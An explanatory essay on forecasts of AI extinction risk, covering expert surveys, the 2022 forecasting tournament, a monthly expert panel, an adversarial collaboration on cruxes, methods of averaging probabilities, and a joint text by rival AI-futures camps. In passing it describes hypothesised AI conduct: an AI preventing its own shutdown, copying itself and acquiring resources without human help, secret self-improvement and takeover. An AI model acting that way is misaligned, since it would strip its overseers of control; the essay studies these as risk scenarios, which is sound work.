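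He attributes this variety to people imagining different futures. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, and others pictured AI that runs its own factories or thinks in ways no human could follow. If a small group of worried people at one event differed this much, the thousands who answer a survey question about "advanced AI" surely do too, so some of the disagreement in every survey must be about which future the question describes.

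### Who wants to slow down

A researcher who won't forecast extinction may still be willing to say how fast the field should move. Sandle reported the majority for slowing or stopping frontier development in an article of 7 November 2026, and took it as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

What a majority shows depends heavily on who was in the sample. A majority among NeurIPS authors would be strong evidence for Sandle's reading, but one among people like those at the February summit would be unsurprising. The result also depends on which answers the survey counts as support for slowing down. Field gave his respondents four options for when to build artificial general intelligence: never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Someone who picks the third could count as a supporter or an opponent of slowing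 down, depending on how fast they think it is being built now.

People can also want a slower pace for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction, such as jobs or fraud.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their main results cover 327 people who had recently published in the field. According to IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes*, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause catastrophic outcomes this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". 73% agreed that automation could plausibly bring social change on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

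In the survey by Michael's team, 36% of respondents agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war was plausible. "Plausible" is a weak enough word that a researcher who puts the chance at 2% might agree, as might one who puts it at 60%. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and wrote that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael's team concluded that 36% was an underestimate of how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is fair if "negative impacts" includes smaller harms, but these objections are no reason to think that more than 36% saw a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war as plausible.

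Unusually, Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their peers would answer the survey. On many issues the predictions were badly wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed scaling up existing methods would solve the field's practical problems, and underestimated how many thought ideas from linguistics and other disciplines were important.

The researchers were guessing about people whose papers they read and whose talks they attended, on questions central to their own work. One likely cause of their error is that enthusiasts for scaling were louder than everyone else, so colleagues overestimated their number. Researchers can easily misjudge each other's views on extinction in the same way, since many rarely discuss it at work. A scientist who tells a journalist that nobody serious in the field believes in the risk, or that everyone is privately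 terrified, may be sincere and still have little idea what colleagues think.

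## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over extinction probabilities

Most people who answer a survey question about extinction do so once, quickly and alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, instead gave people four months, offered money for good forecasts and good arguments, and had them discuss their answers with people who disagreed. Even so, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

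### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The participants worked through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
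3. The institute merged these teams, so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each team read the written arguments of another team, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

A correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. Well-argued explanations also won prizes.

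The institute's account of the AI results, which Rose Hadshar co-wrote, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

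The second outcome, which the tournament defines as extinction, is much narrower than the one in the AI Impacts question, which also includes permanent and severe disempowerment. Someone who expects AI to take over but leave a million people alive would give a high probability in the AI Impacts survey and a low one in the tournament. The difference between the experts' 3% and the surveyed researchers' 5% may therefore overstate or understate how much the two groups disagree.

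Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of avoiding existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The people with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The median for extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried, because the second group had only five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar's account acknowledges that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high reciprocal score can reflect familiarity with the group.

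### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will ever embarrass them. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

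That explanation is plausible, but it fits the sceptics as well. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% is even less likely to be embarrassed, because the world will probably survive whether or not that estimate is right. And people may overestimate how worried others are simply because their own friends are worried.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the more concerned superforecasters, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly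 with anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Such slow exchanges between strangers allow little debate, so the tournament is weaker evidence than it first seems that discussion can't resolve the dispute.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure comes from 29 people and can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

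Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, asked whether someone who disagrees with both the experts and the superforecasters should defer to them. He saw no good reason to ignore the result, since the participants were competent and the incentives looked sensible, but McCluskey's account suggested to him that he had already rejected the sceptics' arguments. He lowered his estimate for AI extinction from 33% to 20–25%, and joked that he was following the example of the two groups, who hadn't listened to each other either. The joke honestly describes how people treat such numbers, but relying on McCluskey, one frustrated participant, to summarise the sceptics' case is risky.

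ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4 had also come out, and they mostly kept their old answers. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period.

### Checking the first forecasts

The tournament included short-range questions partly so that people could check later who had been right. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school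 students:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Together they probably favour the experts by less than 10 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 or so obtained by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent.

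The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters where technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member did better than simply extending the current trend.

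What does this imply about extinction? Superforecasters' low number might come from thinking that powerful AI is far off, in which case their errors about progress would undermine it. A survey after the tournament lets us test this. It asked participants to assume that AGI, which here meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070:

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
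|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The top row differs from the main results because fewer people took this survey. Even if superforecasters had been certain that AGI was coming, their median would have been 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption. A mistake about the speed of AI progress could therefore explain a factor of about four, but not the whole disagreement. Most of the remainder must concern what happens once such AI exists, and a score on a mathematics test has little bearing on that. According to Hadshar, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might want to prevent its own shutdown, and might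 need to succeed only once.

The institute also checked whether accuracy on the short-range questions was correlated with views about long-range risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This makes it harder to settle the dispute by asking the best forecasters, though the scored questions cover barely three years and many were not about AI. A better test will come in 2030, when the institute will score a forecast of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

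### A monthly panel, and a vote mistaken for a probability

The institute started a larger exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. More than 300 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists answer a new set of questions every month or so, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are a much broader group than the tournament had, and the regular questions let the institute see whether people change their minds.

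One of the first questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", but the report described this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

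Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose Anna is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both can forecast a 23% share for "rapid", though Anna sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it and Ben sees a 23% chance. Ben might just as reasonably answer 0%, the share he thinks most likely.

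A co-author of the report defended the design, arguing that a future vote gives the institute something to score, so it can reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That is a fair reason to ask about a vote, but not to describe the answer as something else. The team soon rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also complained that the choices were slanted. Respondents had no "none of these" option, and even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and people who disagree this much about the present will picture different futures when they read the same description.

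### What the panel thought in 2026

By the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters disagreed less than they once had, at least on timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had.

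The panel's questions on catastrophe ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. They used the tournament's threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid progress, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives them with no assumption about progress:

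| Expert median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figure in the middle row is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for 2100, even though AI had since improved far faster than they expected. The simplest explanation is that the two groups contain different people, and that the tournament recruited unusually worried ones. The two figures therefore don't show that concern fell.

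The bottom row matters because the panel has tended to underestimate progress. Only 23% of its experts initially expected AI to have more or less mastered FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI scored 94% on it in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, the same month. Todd, who is on the panel, admits that his own forecasts were mostly too slow, though faster than most people's.

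Some other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a separate set of forecasts for that year and found the medians mostly close. Its forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. This suggests that forecasts of AI progress a year ahead can be accurate. But if the panel's experts have underestimated the pace of progress, and they think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does, then by their own reasoning 5% is probably too low.

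The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. A single plane crash could meet that threshold, so these forecasts are weak evidence about extinction, but they show that superforecasters don't give low probabilities to everything involving AI.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

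In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore all of these figures. They considered three ways of justifying a probability and concluded that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is to count how often similar cases ended badly, as insurers do with house fires. Forecasters don't agree on which cases are similar to AI, a set statisticians call the reference class. Comparing AI with earlier technologies gives a very different estimate from comparing it with the arrival of humans among other animals.

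The second method is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can work out the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they agree on the laws of motion. No theory of advanced AI is as widely accepted, and the two sides disagree about the assumptions that any calculation would need.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and survival would provide little evidence of who is good at it. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. Roughly 112 separate worlds would have to survive to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

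Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about the risk are more likely to study it. And they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which one group's hunches don't provide.

Much of this is right, and the tournament's organisers conceded part of it before the tournament began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is so slow. The accuracy check then made this problem worse, because skill on short-range questions wasn't associated with any particular long-range forecast.

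The most important reply is that policy bets on a guess anyway. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster, and that a government values avoiding the disaster at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if

probability of disaster × 1/10 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

which means if the probability is above 0.1%. A government that adopts the measure is acting as if the risk is higher than that, and a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk is lower. Refusing to name a number doesn't get either of them out of the bet. Grace defended her surveys in much the same way.

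Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this kind of calculation would justify almost any restriction, even if the risk were one in a billion, because one can set the loss of humanity and all its descendants as high as one likes. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the existential risk were negligible. This is sensible advice for choosing where to start, but it excludes measures that are justified only if the risk is substantial, such as halting the development of the most advanced AI. Ruling those out means acting as if the risk is too low to need them, which is again a guess about the probability. How cautious to be when nobody knows the probability is a question about values that better forecasts wouldn't fully settle.

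Scott Alexander had described a cruder mistake in a blog post the year before. He called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed how unpredictable the effects of AI were while arguing for going ahead with it. Alexander pointed out that if astronomers saw a vast alien spaceship heading for Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

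Narayanan and Kapoor say that the estimates are unreliable, but they don't conclude from this that the danger is absent. Readers who cite them as a reason to relax make that error. The opposite error is to argue that a catastrophe is likely because nobody can rule it out. Complete ignorance wouldn't support either a low estimate such as 0.1% or a high one such as 50%.

Forecasts can also show where two people disagree, even when neither forecast deserves much trust. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without probabilities to refer to. For example, without the figures from the post-tournament survey, one could easily have assumed that superforecasters were relaxed only because they didn't expect powerful AI.

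### Combining 20% with 0.1%

A policymaker who does want to use the estimates must decide how to combine them, and with AI risk the method can matter more than the data. Take one adviser who says 20% and another who says 0.1%. (These are close to the medians of the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.) The ordinary average is

(20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 10.05%.

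Many forecasters prefer to average on a scale of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

1. 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.
2. 0.1% is odds of 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001.
3. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.25 × 0.001, or about 0.0158.
4. As a probability, that is 0.0158 ÷ 1.0158, or about 1.6%.

The same two opinions give a combined risk of either 10% or 1.6%, depending on the formula used to combine them. If a policy is justified only when the risk exceeds 5%, the choice of formula determines whether to adopt it. Using the median doesn't resolve this, because the median of two numbers is their average.

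The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one adviser has the right picture of the world but has no idea which one. There is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, so the overall risk is at least 10%, whatever the other adviser thinks.

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same answer whether the policymaker combines the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose both advisers agree that some discovery should multiply the odds of disaster by ten. Their estimates become about 71% and 1%, which average 36%. But if the policymaker had averaged first and then applied the discovery to the 10% figure, the answer would be 53%. It seems odd that the order should matter. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer is about 14% either way.

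The geometric mean is very sensitive to very small numbers. If the second adviser says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the ordinary average stays at 10%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.6% to 0.05%. If any adviser says zero, the combined estimate is zero, whatever the others think. This is a serious problem when people struggle to tell such numbers apart, and the experiment in which a "1 in X" format cut the public's answers nearly a million-fold suggests that many do. The ordinary average is more sensitive to high estimates, so one alarmed adviser can keep it high.

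Neither the ordinary average nor the geometric mean of odds is correct in general. The choice matters much less for the tournament, where 0.38% and 3% combine to 1.7% with the ordinary average and 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds. When the two methods give very different answers, as they do for estimates of 20% and 0.1%, reporting both estimates and asking why they differ is better than giving a single combined number, which mostly hides the disagreement.

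### The 10% answer from language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

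The close agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent sources would be, because the models learned from much the same text, including published surveys of experts, and their developers then shaped how they respond. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and are plausibly an average of what people have written. In Goldman's terms, the models resemble followers of the same guru, and counting their answers alongside the human estimates they came from would count the same opinions twice.

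More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as copying. The more capable models may account for something about the danger that the others miss, or they may have learned more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change, which could help separate these explanations.

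The Forecasting Research Institute now uses language models as forecasters. Since September 2026 it has published the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12.3%, more than double the 5% from the institute's human experts. The institute takes these forecasts seriously because in July an AI matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds. The tournament found no link between human forecasters' short-range accuracy and any particular view of the long-range risks, and nobody has yet shown such a link for AI forecasters.

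## Opponents who worked through their disagreement together

Some participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for how little they agreed, since it spread slow discussions over dozens of questions. In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and one central question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the "concerned" participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%.

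The institute used an adversarial collaboration, which usually has three steps:

1. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly.
2. Before any evidence comes in, the two sides agree on which results would move each of them towards the other.
3. They gather the evidence, often with a neutral umpire.

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the participants looked for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100.

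### How one crux would move two people

The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. METR tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

In their 2024 report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the answers of a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. The team ranked the 121 possible pairs of opponents by how far this crux would narrow each pair's disagreement, and Blake and Yael were in the middle.

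| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree *more*, because Yael will be much more worried and Blake will barely move. They will get closer only if nothing turns up. To work out the expected gap, the team combined their two forecasts of the crux into one, about 22%, using the geometric mean of odds:

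(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points.

So learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35%.

One reason the figure is so small is that people can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. If Yael expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she ought to lower it today. Under her own forecast of the crux, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Under Blake's, it is 20.9, because he thinks the abilities are less likely to appear and so expects Yael to lower her estimate. If a crux barely moves one of them, it can narrow the gap on average only to the extent that they disagree about what will happen.

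### Eight weeks of reading and video calls

The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the other side, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance above 10%. It found 11 AI safety and generalist researchers through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism community.

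Participants argued on a private forum and had a one-on-one call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Together with the organisers they produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into quick questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and developed four questions for about an hour's work.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The institute gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and arranged three sessions where they could question AI risk specialists. It doesn't describe giving the concerned group similar readings or sessions on the sceptical case. The study is therefore a fairly good test of whether the case for worry persuades patient sceptics, but a weaker test of whether the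 sceptical case persuades concerned people.

The concerned group moved more, though mostly for other reasons. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, after GPT-4 came out. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so that participant may have been as worried as before about permanent disempowerment. Only one cited a better understanding of a disputed question, how often other species died out after humans arrived.

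### The cruxes they found

The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
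| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Fast economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, was nearly useless as a crux, and much faster growth was no better at bringing people together. Ten of the 22 said a year of more than 15% world growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had powerful AI under control, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

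For each side, the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something important. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. If superforecasters all wait for one another to change their minds, none of them will do so first, and an outsider will learn very little from their continued agreement.

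The small differences between cruxes aren't reliable. One question, about AI disasters that kill growing numbers of people, had a quick version and a careful one. The median concerned participant's estimate after such disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the careful one. Rosenberg and colleagues say that, with so few participants, they can't robustly tell many of the questions apart.

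### Which explanations survived

**Misunderstanding** was a poor explanation for the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For instance, the concerned participants knew that sceptics distrust long chains of theory and think it would be very hard to kill every last person.

The match was incomplete, however. The sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to kill everyone, and that there is little evidence AI would want to harm large numbers of people. Neither point appears among the main themes the team drew from the concerned group's summaries. The team named timing and AI's likely goals among the main sources of disagreement, so misunderstanding may explain a little more of the dispute than they concluded.

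**Different short-range expectations** explained only a small part of the gap. A typical participant would learn 5–10% as much from their best single crux as from being told whether the catastrophe happens. The team didn't ask what people would think if several cruxes came true together, which might matter more. One of the quick questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. AI has since solved such problems, but both groups had said in advance that this would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

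**Different long-range expectations** explained much more of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected that important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI.

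The team also asked about a wider set of disasters, which included AI halving the world's population or making human life miserable:

| Median chance of at least one such disaster | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.) Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides agree more over longer periods. That's true, but much of the agreement comes from the wider definition of disaster. The concerned group's final median for extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of disasters by the same date it was less than five times as high. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could do terrible damage this century but not wipe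 out humanity.

**Different worldviews** also remained a plausible explanation for the disagreement, though the hardest to test, because no event before 2030 can show which worldview is right. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a cleverer species, reached their continent. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

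*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critique of forecasting research, rates this study above the others it discusses but argues that such exercises don't give readers a model of the world. The criticism is fair, because a reader learns that Blake's estimate is 0.20% and what would change it, but can't work out how he got that number from his reasons.

### The joint text of 2025

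Two rival accounts of AI's future appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction were too unreliable for policy.

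That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they couldn't find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, and the others rewrote it until they could all accept it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in November.

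Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. They agreed on eleven points:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
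4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency rules, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers are good.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
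10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. A secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Points 1 and 2 are easy to agree on, since each side can accept both without changing its view of the future. The agreement on point 11 is more impressive, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such a burst would happen but accepted that a secret one could be catastrophic.

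They still disagreed about whether companies could build strong AGI in the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor thought building it would take long experience in the real world, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. On the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. These three also thought alignment was essential for strong AGI because other ways of controlling it would fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor trusted those methods more.

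Narayanan and Kapoor said their view will have failed if companies deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, but the test is loose enough that people can argue about whether today's AI agents pass it.

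Asterisk's joint text sets no equally clear test for the *AI 2027* side, but their scenario did contain dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%.

### Did they keep to it?

The *AI 2027* team abandoned point 4 within a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The team's forecast dates moved only slightly earlier over the summer (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

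The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to strong AGI, and the date is a year earlier than the one in point 4. They also called for an industry-wide pause, which the joint text had not mentioned.

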